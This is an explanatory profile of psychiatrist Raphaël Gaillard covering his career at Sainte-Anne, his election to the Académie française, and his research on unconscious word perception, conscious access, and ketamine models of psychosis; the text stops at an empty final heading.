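# Raphaël Gaillard: psychiatrist, researcher and essayist at Sainte-Anne

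## Who is Raphaël Gaillard, and what posts has he held?

Raphaël Gaillard, born in Paris in 1976, is a French psychiatrist and neuroscientist. He is professor of psychiatry at Université Paris Cité and runs a large department at Sainte-Anne, the best-known psychiatric hospital in Paris. He has published experiments on how the brain processes words that people do not consciously see, and others on ketamine, an anaesthetic that can also relieve depression. The Académie française, the forty-member body that compiles the official dictionary of French, elected him in April 2024.

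People who follow AI usually come across him through *L'Homme augmenté*, his 2024 essay comparing AI with the invention of writing. He came to the subject through hospital work and psychology experiments, not computing. Even so, when the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin interviewed him after his election, most of the questions were about AI and other new technology, and how they would affect doctors.

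*Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard*, the speech with which the historian Pascal Ory welcomed him to the Académie in May 2025, gives the fullest account of his career. Such speeches are meant to flatter the new member, but its dates match the career table that Le Quotidien du médecin printed a year earlier, for the steps that appear in both.

### Training

Gaillard sat the competitive first-year medical examination at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in 1994. He then won a place at the École normale supérieure, a small and very selective Paris school that trains researchers and academics. He entered by an unusual route, the "F/S" competition, which offered only four places and tested biology and chemistry together, linking them through molecular biochemistry. According to Ory, Gaillard is among the minority of students admitted this way who go on to practise medicine.

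The school let him explore different subjects. He studied economics with Daniel Cohen and through him discovered neuroeconomics, which combines brain science, psychology and economics to explain how people make decisions. He also read about cognitive neuroscience, whose leading French figures were Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene. He did not go on to a full-time research career, though it was the obvious next step.

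In 2000 he began his hospital internship, the years of paid work in which a French doctor trains in a speciality. He worked in infectious diseases and intensive care, and rode with the SAMU, the French emergency service that sends doctors out in ambulances. He took about two more years to settle on psychiatry.

Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who studies consciousness, supervised both of Gaillard's theses. The first, the dissertation that every French doctor must defend to qualify, earned him his medical degree from Université Paris Descartes in 2004. Jean-Pierre Olié, a professor of psychiatry at Sainte-Anne, chaired the jury. The second, in 2007, was for a research doctorate in neuroscience and grew out of the work on reading and unconscious perception. Dehaene and the psychiatrist Philippe Fossati sat on its jury. So by his early thirties Gaillard had ties to both the Paris laboratories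 that study consciousness and university psychiatry at Sainte-Anne, and he has kept them.

He also did postdoctoral research on ketamine at the University of Cambridge. Ory gives no dates, but this was presumably between his doctorate and his appointment as a professor five years later.

### The post and the department

In 2012 Gaillard became a PU-PH, short for *professeur des universités–praticien hospitalier*. The post combines a university professorship with a senior hospital position, and its holder is supposed to teach, do research and treat patients. French academic medicine rests on this arrangement. Ory joked about the hyphen in the title, which he thought summed Gaillard up. He also credited him with about fifty articles in French peer-reviewed journals and 113 in international ones. These totals don't show how much of the work was Gaillard's own, since clinical papers often have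 a dozen authors.

Sainte-Anne merged with two other psychiatric institutions, Maison-Blanche and Perray-Vaucluse, to form GHU Paris Psychiatrie & Neurosciences. In the January 2024 guide to its services, GHU Paris (2024) counts 60,000 patients, or about one Parisian in forty, and 5,600 staff across 170 sites. Gaillard heads the group's department, or *pôle*, for the 15th arrondissement, the Pôle hospitalo-universitaire psychiatrie Paris 15.

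This department mostly provides ordinary local psychiatry. France organises public mental health care by "sector", a district of around 70,000 people with its own team, and the department covers three sectors, or about 210,000 residents. A person in crisis might first meet its staff in the emergency room of the Georges-Pompidou hospital, then spend some weeks on a secure or open ward at Sainte-Anne, and afterwards attend an outpatient centre or day hospital nearer home. Each sector has its own outpatient centre, all at the same address in the rue Eugène-Millon.

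The department also takes patients whom other psychiatrists have failed to help. It runs an assessment centre for illness that has not responded to the usual treatments. Fabien Vinckier, a psychiatrist in the university service, describes it on his page *Research interest* as specialised in treatment-resistant depression and schizophrenia. The department also has a centre for cognitive remediation, where patients practise mental skills that their illness has weakened, and a unit for deaf people in psychological distress. Rather surprisingly for a department under a neuroscientist, it has an institute of psychoanalysis too, which offers sessions in languages including Chinese and Arabic.

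Ory gave the department's size as 190 beds, about 12,000 patients a year and some 120,000 consultations and other procedures. That would be roughly a tenth of the hospital group's beds and a fifth of its patients, going by the group's own totals. Gaillard's 2015 editorial, *L'héritage de Jean Delay en psychiatrie*, already gave the number of patients as "more than 12,000", a third of all the psychiatric patients at Sainte-Anne. At that time the department included a university service under Marie-Odile Krebs, which among other things saw young adults before a psychosis had fully developed. By January 2024 Krebs headed a separate department, and the clinic for adolescents and young adults had moved there. Because the patient figure barely changed despite this reorganisation, it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

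As head of department, Gaillard oversees two heads of service. The 2024 GHU Paris guide lists Marion Plaze for one of the three sectors and Pierre de Maricourt for the other two. Part of Gaillard's role is to speak for psychiatry in public. During the Covid-19 epidemic, he complained to *Le Monde* that the authorities had treated psychiatry like a peacetime luxury and simply forgotten it when handing out masks. *Le Quotidien du médecin* picked up the remark.

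He made a more considered complaint about the PU-PH system in the 2015 editorial. At the time, psychiatric hospitals received their funding regardless of how many patients they treated, while universities measured publications closely. A professor with both jobs therefore had a strong incentive to favour the laboratory over local care, which nobody measured. Gaillard thought this would harm patients in two ways, by slowing progress on treatment and by leaving them with doctors who no longer applied what they knew to the care they gave. He wanted funding to take account of activity, and he told the health minister so in person. He had a stake in the matter, because his department had a third of the hospital's patients and would benefit from such a rule. He conceded that paying hospitals by activity can have perverse effects, probably worse ones in psychiatry than elsewhere.

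He has chaired sub-section 49-03 of the Conseil national des universités, the national council that assesses French academics. The sub-section covers adult psychiatry and has a say in who becomes a PU-PH, so its chair is influential in a small profession.

Gaillard also has strong opinions about how medical schools teach. In the interview with Le Quotidien du médecin, he criticized the multiple-choice questions that dominate French medical examinations. He argued that ticking boxes never requires students to rank what they know, even though some causes of chest pain are far more urgent than others. He called abandoning that ranking "a cognitive aberration". He also criticized the newer practical examinations with simulated cases, which he expected to be costly and probably unfair. He would bring back written reasoning and have students read more fiction, because he thinks a doctor's first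 task is to follow a patient's story. He offered this as a teacher's judgment and cited no trial comparing examination formats.

The latest public record of his posts is a press-agency caption from May 2025, ImageLink Global's *Raphael Gaillard Inducted Into The Academie Francaise* (2025). It lists him as professor at Université Paris Cité and head of the university department at Sainte-Anne, the same two titles Ory gave him on the day. He signed the 2015 editorial as head of department, so he has held that post for at least a decade.

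### *L'Encéphale* and Jean Delay

Gaillard is co-editor-in-chief of *L'Encéphale*, a French psychiatry journal, and chairs the scientific committee of the congress of the same name, which brings together about 4,000 French-speaking psychiatrists every year. In 2015 he wrote that *L'Encéphale* was the only French journal of its kind in Medline, the American index that doctors worldwide use to search the medical literature. He added that he and his colleagues were about to open the journal to articles in English so that French work could reach more readers.

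Jean Delay once co-directed the same journal, and Gaillard has presented himself more than once as Delay's heir. Delay held the chair of psychiatry at Sainte-Anne in the mid-twentieth century. In the early 1950s, he and Pierre Deniker showed that chlorpromazine, which a drug company had made for other purposes, could calm psychotic symptoms. It was the first antipsychotic and allowed many patients to live outside the asylum. Delay was also a writer who published a long study of the young André Gide, and in 1959 he became the first psychiatrist in the Académie française.

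Part of what Gaillard takes from Delay is a way of working. In *L'héritage de Jean Delay en psychiatrie* he describes a doctor who moved between science and literature until doing so became part of how he treated people. Gaillard sees the legacy as the ability to connect knowledge with care. It also includes a certain tolerance. Delay kept his distance from psychoanalysis but invited experienced analysts into his service, and Jacques Lacan held his weekly seminar in its lecture theatre for about ten years. This history makes it less surprising that Gaillard's department has an institute of psychoanalysis.

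He also likes a remark of Delay's, which Ory repeated at the reception, that the trouble in neurology is with memory and in psychiatry with *a* memory. A neurologist's patient has lost all or part of a faculty, while a psychiatrist's patient may remember perfectly well and be ill because of one particular memory. A researcher who measures memory as a general function can easily miss the second case. Gaillard, who does both kinds of work, called the formula "as dazzling as it is terse".

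Ory even saw Gaillard becoming Delay's successor. At the hospital, though, Henri Lôo and Jean-Pierre Olié, whom Gaillard calls his masters, led the university service between Delay and Gaillard. Gaillard still has symbolic links to Delay. The university wards moved into a renovated Jean Delay building, which the health minister opened in September 2014, and Delay's daughter Florence, herself an academician, presented Gaillard with his ceremonial sword in May 2025.

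### Prizes and the Académie française

The Académie des sciences gave Gaillard its Maria and Philippe Halphen prize in 2019. In 2022 the Académie française awarded its Jacques de Fouchier prize to his first essay, *Un coup de hache dans la tête*, which deals with madness and creativity. On 25 April 2024 the Académie française elected him to seat 16, vacant since the death of the former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. At 47, he became its youngest member. By Ory's count he is the sixteenth doctor of medicine to join since the 1630s, and Delay is the only other psychiatrist among them.

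Ory and Gaillard gave different reasons for Gaillard's election to the Académie. Speaking for the Académie, Ory said that it was receiving a doctor who could write, and that Gaillard's post at Sainte-Anne had nothing to do with it. Gaillard told Le Quotidien du médecin that the honour went to medicine as a whole. He said the dictionary needs people who understand technical words, and doctors know a wider range of them than most. He added that the vote perhaps showed a growing awareness of what neuroscience and AI mean for human beings. Ory did call Gaillard's second essay extremely urgent because AI was advancing so fast, but he singled out the writing for praise.

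The formal reception took place on 22 May 2025. Custom requires a new member to praise the previous holder of the seat, and in *Discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard* (2025), Gaillard discussed the way Giscard spoke. The president's diction had been clear when he was a minister but became increasingly mannered later. Gaillard attributed this to the solitude of power, and even more to the shock of an engineer's mind that could no longer make the world work as it should. He said he was not making a clinical judgment, and the idea is better read as a literary portrait because nobody could test it.

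The portrait led Gaillard to argue that the form of speech, including its rhythm, turns of phrase and even adverbs, reveals how a mind works. He also argued that nobody is master of the language they use: "We are the object of language." He gave the example of a consultation, where patient and doctor search together for the right words, sometimes for a single word they can really agree on. He believes their trust in each other begins there.

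## What did his early research show about reading and unconscious perception?

In his first experiments, in the 2000s, Gaillard studied how the brain processes written words. He worked with Stanislas Dehaene and two neurologists, Laurent Cohen and his thesis supervisor, Lionel Naccache. The group wanted to know whether the brain registers only the letter shapes of a word that a person does not consciously see, or also its meaning. They also wanted to know what changes when the person does see the word. They call that change conscious access, the step by which information the brain has already processed becomes available for a person to report.

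Gaillard was first author of three of the four papers that matter most here. In this field, the first author usually does much of the hands-on work within a larger team.

### A patient who lost fluent reading

Cohen and Dehaene had proposed that a small region on the underside of the brain, towards the back left, identifies strings of letters whatever their position or case. They named it the visual word form area. The idea was controversial, partly because people have been reading for only a few thousand years, which seems too short a time for a brain region specialised for reading to evolve. Scans had also shown only that the region was active during reading, not that reading depended on it, as Scientific American's *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost* explained in 2006. Stroke patients with damage there often read badly, but their damage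 always extended to other areas.

The group was able to run a much cleaner test with a 46-year-old man with epilepsy. Surgeons planned to remove a small piece of cortex close to his visual word form area, so the researchers could examine his reading before and after. Before the operation he recognised words quickly, however long they were. Two weeks after it he complained of trouble reading, and at six months each additional letter still added about 100 milliseconds to the time he took to read a word. He had pure alexia, a loss of fluent reading in someone who can still see and speak normally, and he read words letter by letter. He had no such trouble recognising other kinds of things.

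Gaillard and his colleagues published the case in *Neuron* in 2006. *Pure alexia as a disconnection syndrome* (Epelbaum, Pinel and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up that Gaillard co-wrote, gave more detail. Before surgery, the man read words flashed for 200 milliseconds normally, but six months afterwards he got 42% wrong. Briefly shown words no longer activated his visual word form area, while faces, houses and tools still produced their usual responses in other brain areas.

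The surgeons had left the visual word form area in place and cut slightly behind it, and it still responded when the patient had time to spell a word out. Epelbaum and colleagues therefore compared scans of his white matter, the brain's wiring, from before the operation, two weeks after it and six months after it. The area looked intact, but it had lost its input because the bundle of fibres running to it from the visual cortex had progressively degenerated. Ory credited Gaillard with demonstrating the "causal role" of the left occipito-temporal cortex in recognising words. That is right about the cortex in general, but the case is weaker evidence about the visual word form area alone.

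Later work has mostly supported the finding. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, temporarily produced the same kind of reading loss by passing a current through this part of a patient's brain. Her accuracy on single words was 99% before and after the current and 71% during it. But Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012), in *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, described a stroke patient with extensive damage to the region who learned to read many words aloud again, though longer ones remained harder. The region seems necessary for taking in a whole word at a glance, though people can apparently read slowly without it.

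### How to hide a word

The group used masking to study words that people do not see. They showed a row of hash signs for 71 milliseconds, then a word for 29 milliseconds, then a row of ampersands. Viewers see the symbols but no word. Without the ampersands, the same 29-millisecond word is easy to read. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest that masking works because the second image cuts short the activity that would normally follow the first wave, which still travels forward from the visual cortex.

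Psychologists had used masking since the 1980s to argue that people take in the meaning of unseen words, but critics had repeatedly found simpler explanations. *L'enregistrement de l'amygdale révèle un accès inconscient au sens des mots* (Gaillard and Naccache, 2005) describes an example. Volunteers who had repeatedly classed the visible words "smut" and "bile" as negative then responded to a hidden "smile" as if it were negative too. They had learned to press a button for certain word fragments, and the meaning of "smile" played no part. A convincing experiment had to use hidden words that participants never saw openly during the test.

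The research also required precise timing. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity and blur together events a fraction of a second apart. If a seen word and an unseen word set off the same activity at first, and only the seen word kept it going, a scanner would show only that the seen word produced more activity. Electrodes inside the brain record voltage millisecond by millisecond from tissue within about a centimetre.

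Some patients with epilepsy that drugs do not control have electrodes implanted so that surgeons can find where the seizures start, and they can take part in experiments while they are in hospital. Nobody implants electrodes in healthy people for such experiments, so researchers have to accept small numbers of participants, brains affected by epilepsy and medication, and electrodes placed where the surgeons needed them.

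### Unseen words and the amygdala

*A direct intracranial record of emotions evoked by subliminal words* (Naccache, Gaillard and colleagues, 2005) reported the group's first experiment on hidden emotional words. Three women with epilepsy had electrodes in or near the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that responds to threats. They were shown threatening words such as "danger" and neutral ones such as "cousin", and had to say which kind each word was, even when they had seen nothing. The researchers used separate lists for the masked and visible words, which ruled out the "smile" problem.

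The patients did no better than chance on masked words and afterwards recognised none of them. Yet threatening masked words produced a different voltage from neutral ones at five of the ten amygdala electrodes. The difference began about 800 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 870. With visible words it peaked earlier, at around 600 to 650 milliseconds.

Researchers had thought that frightening faces reach the amygdala by a fast route that bypasses the cortex. Written words cannot take this route because the brain must recognise the letters and find the meaning before it can respond with fear, which may explain the delay. Naccache and colleagues accepted that three medicated patients might not represent everyone, but noted that the patients' seizures did not involve the amygdalas they recorded from.

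### Emotional words near the threshold

Ory told the Académie that Gaillard's name appeared in two leading American journals in 2006, then described words changing the activity of the brain's emotional regions. That result was from 2005. For the second 2006 paper, in *PNAS*, Gaillard and his colleagues tested healthy volunteers, in groups of 12 and 24, and measured only what they reported, without recording brain activity.

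In *Le contenu émotionnel des mots peut moduler leur accès à la conscience* (2006), Gaillard, Del Cul and colleagues tested whether emotional words cross the threshold of visibility more easily. This time the words were close to that threshold. The researchers varied the interval between the start of the word and the mask from 33 milliseconds, when people could read few words, to 100 milliseconds, when they could read most of them.

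An earlier experiment by others had suggested that they do, but it mixed easy and hard conditions. Volunteers might have seen "danger" clearly, remembered it better than a dull word, and so recognised it later from a glimpse. Gaillard's group therefore showed half the words with masking that grew stronger over five blocks, and the other half with masking that grew weaker. In the middle block the interval was 67 milliseconds for all the words, but the volunteers had previously seen only the first half of the words clearly.

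Having seen a word before helped people read it. Emotion also helped, independently of prior exposure. People read threatening words more often than neutral ones even if they had never consciously seen them during the experiment. Their ratings of how visible each word was followed the same pattern. The difference between threatening and neutral words also held for pairs that look almost alike, such as *hache* and *vache* (axe and cow), so the shapes of the words were not a likely cause.

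When volunteers misread a threatening word, they were more likely to report some other negative word than when they misread a neutral one. Gaillard and colleagues took this to mean that volunteers had picked up the word's emotional tone but not the word itself. That interpretation is reasonable, but volunteers near the threshold may consciously see a few letters, which could also influence their guesses. The 2005 recordings are better evidence on this point because those patients consciously saw nothing they could use. The 2006 study adds healthy subjects and an effect on what people see.

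Studies disagree about whether people process the meaning of words they don't consciously see. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion in Chinese Words Could Not Be Extracted in Continuous Flash Suppression*, hid words by another method, showing flashing patterns to one eye and the word to the other. They failed to replicate an earlier result with Chinese words and noted that studies in different languages contradicted one another. Ghio, Cassone and Tettamanti (2025), in *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks*, used the same method in a scanner and found responses to the meaning of unseen words. Naccache later qualified his own position. According to the Paris Brain Institute's *unconscious under conscious influence*, he and Benjamin Rohaut concluded that unconscious processing of meaning is real but depends heavily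 on conscious influences. This dependence may be one reason results vary so much between experiments.

### Four markers of conscious access

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) is the most ambitious of the papers. The researchers used the 2005 masking procedure, with a longer final mask, on ten epilepsy patients with 176 usable recording sites across the brain. Each patient went through 548 trials. In some trials, a blank screen replaced the word. The researchers subtracted the response to these blank trials to isolate the response to the word from the response to the surrounding symbols.

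For roughly the first 200 milliseconds, masked and visible words produced similar activity that spread forward from the back of the brain. After that, the response to masked words faded, while the response to visible words grew and spread. Overall, 24% of sites responded to masked words and 69% to visible ones. The difference was larger in the frontal lobe, where 6 of 19 sites responded to masked words and 18 of 19 to visible ones.

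The researchers compared four measures:

| Marker | Masked words | Visible words | When they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Brief change, 60 ms on average | Sustained change, 378 ms on average | From 215 ms at the back of the brain, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe |
| Strength of rhythms | Small early rise in fast "high-gamma" activity (50–100 Hz) | Large, lasting rise in high gamma, with a drop in slower alpha and beta rhythms | From 200 ms, most clearly at 300–500 ms |
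| Synchrony between sites | No overall increase | Increase in the beta rhythm (13–30 Hz) | 300–500 ms |
| Granger causality | No significant increase | Large increase in both directions | Slightly at 200–300 ms, mainly at 300–500 ms |

The last two measures are about communication. Synchrony means that the rhythms at two sites keep a steady relation from trial to trial. To test Granger causality, the researchers predicted the signal at one site from its previous 20 milliseconds, then added the previous 20 milliseconds from a second site. If the prediction improved, the second site was probably influencing the first, although a third site driving both could produce the same result.

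No single marker was enough to identify conscious access, since masked words also changed the voltage and briefly raised high-gamma activity. Gaillard and colleagues argued that the signature of conscious access is all four markers occurring together, late and sustained, and that they reflect the same event in different ways.

Computer simulations had led the researchers to expect long-distance synchrony in the gamma range, but it appeared in the slower beta range, perhaps because fast rhythms cannot stay synchronized over long distances. They also expected unconscious activity to die away sooner than it did. A quarter of the voltage effects of masked words were still detectable 600 to 700 milliseconds after the word. The late amygdala response found in 2005 had also suggested that unconscious activity can last this long.

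The frontal result is based on limited data. All 19 frontal sites came from two patients, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the outer surface of the frontal lobe that is central to the theory the group was testing.

### The global workspace and its critics

That theory is the global workspace model, which Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux developed into a theory of the brain from the work of the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this model, many specialised networks work unconsciously and in parallel. For a word to become conscious, neurons in the visual cortex must first represent it. The signal must then be strong and last long enough to reach a wider network, particularly in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Finally, signals running in both directions must reinforce each other until activity suddenly sustains itself across the brain, which the group calls "ignition".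 The word is then available for memory, speech and planning. On this theory, being conscious of something means having it available across the brain in this way.

The 2009 results fit well, with an unconscious wave first and a late, widespread response only for words that people saw. They fit less well with neuroscientist Victor Lamme's view that feedback within the visual cortex may be enough for awareness, perhaps 100 to 120 milliseconds after an image appears. Gaillard and colleagues found nothing specific to visible words before 150 milliseconds. But they acknowledged that their two conditions differed in more than awareness, because the mask also degrades the visual signal. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, had partly addressed this problem by also comparing trials on which people saw a masked stimulus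 with trials on which they didn't. They too found a late difference, at about 270 to 400 milliseconds.

A harder objection is that the late activity might reflect deciding and reporting, with awareness having already occurred in the visual cortex. A patient who sees "danger" can classify it, choose a button and remember the word, while one who sees nothing can only guess. Gaillard and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and replied that patients worked at least as hard on the masked words, taking 1,640 milliseconds on average to answer, against 1,300 for visible ones. That shows effort, but guessing hard is different from classifying a word one has read, and the experiment could not separate awareness from what patients did with it.

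A large test by the Cogitate Consortium got closer in 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*, reports an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each predicts. The rival, integrated information theory, places consciousness mainly in densely connected areas at the back of the brain. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures, many of which had nothing to do with their task.

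The results contradicted parts of both theories. Frontal areas did carry information about what people were seeing, which counts against the idea that they only handle reports. But the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of the pictures, and the second burst of ignition that workspace theorists had predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly missing. The researchers also did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the rival theory required. The late difference Gaillard's group recorded in 2009 is still a solid observation, but it is not yet clear whether it is awareness itself or processing that follows awareness.

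### Two kinds of unconscious

These experiments do not test Freud's unconscious. Ory said in his speech that neuroscientists define the cognitive unconscious as whatever is not conscious, while the Freudian unconscious has an internal dynamic, without which psychoanalysts would have no reason to exist. For Freud, the mind keeps certain wishes and memories out of awareness because they are unacceptable, and they return in disguise as dreams, slips or symptoms. In the experiments, a person is unaware of a masked word only because a row of ampersands follows it, and reads the word without any resistance when the ampersands are removed.

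In the 2006 experiment, threatening words reached awareness more easily than neutral ones, which seems to contradict Freud. But Freud was writing about conflicts in a particular person's life, and the word "danger" on a screen may be unrelated to any of them.

Gaillard has not used his experiments to dismiss psychoanalysis. Ory quotes him writing that the raw material of psychiatry is what patients tell their doctors. In his first essay, Gaillard noted that neurosis had disappeared from the international classifications of mental illness, and worried that a new generation of scientific psychiatrists might lose interest in a certain kind of clinical work in the name of rigour.

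## What has he studied in ketamine, psychosis and depression?

In the reading experiments, Gaillard and his colleagues controlled what people saw and recorded how their brains responded. With ketamine, they could change the brain's chemistry for about an hour and see how this affected people's judgement.

Psychiatrists study ketamine for two reasons. At low doses, it briefly gives healthy people experiences that resemble the start of a psychosis, an illness in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. It can also relieve depression within hours, while ordinary antidepressants take weeks. In the experiments he worked on in Cambridge and Paris, Gaillard used ketamine as a model of psychosis.

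### What blocking NMDA receptors does

Neurons excite one another mainly by releasing glutamate, which acts on several kinds of receptor. Ketamine temporarily blocks one of them, the NMDA receptor. NMDA receptors switch on and off more slowly than other glutamate receptors, so the effect of one signal can last until the next arrives. In computer models of neural circuits, this slowness lets a network add up noisy information before it settles on an answer. With weaker NMDA receptors, the simulated network becomes unstable and tends to settle on an answer early, with little evidence.

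Medical findings also suggest a link between this receptor and psychosis. In *Disruption of Conscious Access in Schizophrenia*, Berkovitch, Dehaene and Gaillard (2017) point to a rare brain inflammation in which the immune system attacks NMDA receptors and patients develop psychotic symptoms. They also cite an experiment in which people who had recovered from an episode of schizophrenia received ketamine and had symptoms much like their earlier ones.

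A drug model is useful because the beginning of a psychosis is hard to observe. Most people see a psychiatrist only after their delusions have formed, and treatment then alters their symptoms.

### Learning under ketamine

Gaillard's postdoctoral stay in Cambridge led to a study with the psychiatrist Paul Fletcher's group there. *Confidence and psychosis* (Vinckier, Gaillard and colleagues, 2015) tested 21 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. On two visits at least a week apart, each received ketamine once and salt water once, without knowing which. Ketamine levels averaged 96 nanograms per millilitre of blood plasma, against a target of 100.

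On each trial the volunteers saw one of two unfamiliar symbols and bet either £1 or 10p. One symbol meant an 80% chance of winning and the other an 80% chance of losing, so the best strategy was to bet £1 on the first and 10p on the second. After every 60 trials the symbols swapped meanings without warning. The volunteers had to notice these swaps while ignoring the one outcome in five that went the other way by chance.

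They learned about equally well on both visits until the last ten trials of each block, when they chose the better bet 87.2% of the time on placebo and 81.1% on ketamine. The better bet paid off 80% of the time, so their ketamine score was close to what people get by choosing a bet about as often as it pays off, while on placebo they had started to do better than that.

To find out why, the researchers fitted 27 mathematical models of learning to the choices. In the best one, a learner keeps a running estimate of how well things are going, which the researchers call confidence. When confidence is low, the learner takes every result into account. As it rises, the learner gives more weight to results that fit expectations and less to those that contradict them, and chooses more consistently. Ketamine weakened the influence of confidence, so an unlucky loss could still unsettle a volunteer who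 had already worked out the rule. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas also tracked confidence less closely under the drug.

Vinckier and colleagues describe this state as a persistent doubt. They had predicted that volunteers would have trouble at the end of the blocks, which makes the result more convincing. But the effect was small, and the winning model outperformed the others much less clearly in the ketamine sessions. The model's "confidence" was also calculated from the volunteers' results, and nobody asked them how sure they felt. The size of the learning problem did not match the strength of the odd experiences they reported.

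### Deciding too early

Gaillard then directed a study in Paris with Valentin Wyart, a neuroscientist at the École normale supérieure. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Gaillard also helped conceive the project and raised money for it. Wyart analysed the data and wrote the first draft with Alexandre Salvador.

Salvador, Arnal and colleagues (2022), in *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*, recruited 24 healthy adults. Three took part only in a pilot, two stopped because ketamine made them ill, and the team lost one person's brain recordings, which left 18. Each had one ketamine session and one placebo session, again without knowing which was which. The dose was somewhat higher than in Cambridge. The target was 150 nanograms per millilitre, and the measured level was about 168.

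The volunteers watched sequences of 4, 8 or 12 tilted bars, at about two and a half bars a second, and judged whether each sequence came from an "orange" or a "blue" set. The sets overlapped, so any single bar was only a clue. The ideal method is to score each clue and add up the scores:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓₖ = log [probability of bar k if orange ÷ probability of bar k if blue]

If the total L is above zero, the answer is orange. People make mistakes in this sum, which the researchers modelled as a random error added to each score. Under ketamine, the typical size of that error grew by 19%.

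The researchers also measured how sure people were of their answers, without relying on what they said while feeling strange. After each answer, they offered a lottery with a stated chance of winning, between 60% and 90%. Volunteers could stand by their answer or take the lottery. Because the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty, accuracy was nearly the same in both sessions, at 76.1% on ketamine and 77.9% on placebo. Yet people were less sure of their answers on ketamine, choosing the lottery 42.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% on placebo.

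Electrodes on the scalp helped to show where the process went wrong. The orange and blue directions changed from trial to trial, so the researchers could separate the brain's response to a bar's tilt from its response to the bar's value as evidence. Ketamine left the response to tilt intact but weakened the response to evidence between 250 and 450 milliseconds after each bar, especially for bars that conflicted with the answer the person went on to give. That imbalance grew as the sequence went on.

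Volunteers on ketamine also seemed to prepare their answers too soon. When volunteers were given a placebo, the researchers could predict which hand they would use only in the last 400 milliseconds before the button press, after the signal to respond. When they were given ketamine, the researchers could predict it about 1,460 milliseconds before the press, before the signal had appeared.

Salvador and colleagues attribute these results to what they call premature commitment. Partway through a sequence, a person silently settles on an answer, then counts the clues that support it and discards the rest.

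Suppose someone is trying to work out whether a neighbour is hostile. They start with an open mind, and each piece of evidence doubles the odds one way or the other.

| Clue | Points for "hostile" | Total if every clue counts | Total after committing at the fourth clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a greeting | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slams a door | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds the lift | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whispers on the phone | +1 | 3 | 3 |
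| Carries up the shopping | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Frowns on the stairs | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| Offers coffee | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Waves from the window | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Someone who weighs all the evidence concludes that the neighbour is probably friendly, at odds of two to one. Someone who decides after the whispering that the neighbour is hostile then ignores the friendly gestures but counts the one later frown, and ends up at odds of sixteen to one for hostile. This person is wrong and much surer than the evidence allows.

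Such lapses need not be frequent. In the researchers' simulations, a 5% chance of committing after each bar, from the fourth onwards, was enough to reproduce the main effects. At that rate, commitment occurs in about a third of the 12-bar sequences.

The simulations also suggest how people can be both unsure and hasty. When people discard clues that don't fit, the remaining evidence looks stronger, which eases some of their doubt. With the extra uncertainty of ketamine, simulated participants who never committed early chose the lottery 46.5% of the time. Occasional early commitments lowered the overall rate only slightly, to 44.1%, but the rate was 28.6% on the trials where they occurred. In the real recordings, too, the signs of early commitment were clearest when volunteers stood by their answer.

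If people on ketamine sometimes commit to an answer halfway through the clues and ignore the rest, late clues should on average have less influence on their answers, but they didn't. Salvador and colleagues suggest that the drug also made people forget early clues, which would hide the effect. That is possible, but the measured increase in forgetting was borderline. The evidence for early commitment therefore comes mostly from the brain recordings, and the idea still needs an experiment designed to test it.

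### From doubt to delusion

Both studies found excessive uncertainty in people given ketamine, but their results seem to conflict because the tasks differed. The Cambridge volunteers were learning a rule over many minutes and took misleading results too seriously, while the Paris volunteers were making up their minds within seconds and took conflicting clues too lightly.

Ketamine increased uncertainty, and the hasty decisions offset only a small part of the increase. Ory therefore had the effect backwards when he joked at the Académie that ketamine cures us of uncertainty.

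Salvador and colleagues think that this could happen in psychosis over a longer period. Many patients go through an early phase in which the world feels strange and hard to make sense of. A delusion would begin as a way of coping with this uncertainty, because even an unlikely explanation would bring some relief. Patients would then filter out whatever didn't fit the explanation, and over months they could move from doubt to complete conviction.

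This would matter for treatment. In *A synaptic receptor involved in the emergence of aberrant beliefs* (2022), the LNC2 laboratory's announcement of the study, Gaillard said that existing treatments act on delusions but do little about their causes. He called for clinical trials on how to "increase patients' tolerance to uncertainty in the early stages of psychosis". Wyart compared the bias to the information bubbles of social media, but the experiment used tilted bars, and participants did not form beliefs about the world.

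The larger difficulty is that a volunteer on ketamine isn't ill. The effects last about as long as the infusion, whereas schizophrenia develops over years and changes a person's whole life. The volunteer has agreed to the experience and can guess its cause. Ketamine also causes a feeling of detachment that is distinct from psychosis. No one in either study developed a lasting delusion.

Patients don't always behave as the ketamine model predicts. *Distinct alterations in probabilistic reversal learning across at-risk mental state* describes people at different stages of psychosis doing a learning task with changing rules. Patients in a first episode had trouble sticking to a good strategy after an unexpected bad result, much like the Cambridge volunteers on ketamine. But when the researchers modelled how patients learned, they found a different pattern from the one seen with ketamine. That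 may be partly because the volunteers in the ketamine study did the task twice and so had more practice. It may also mean that similar mistakes can have different causes.

### Conscious access in schizophrenia

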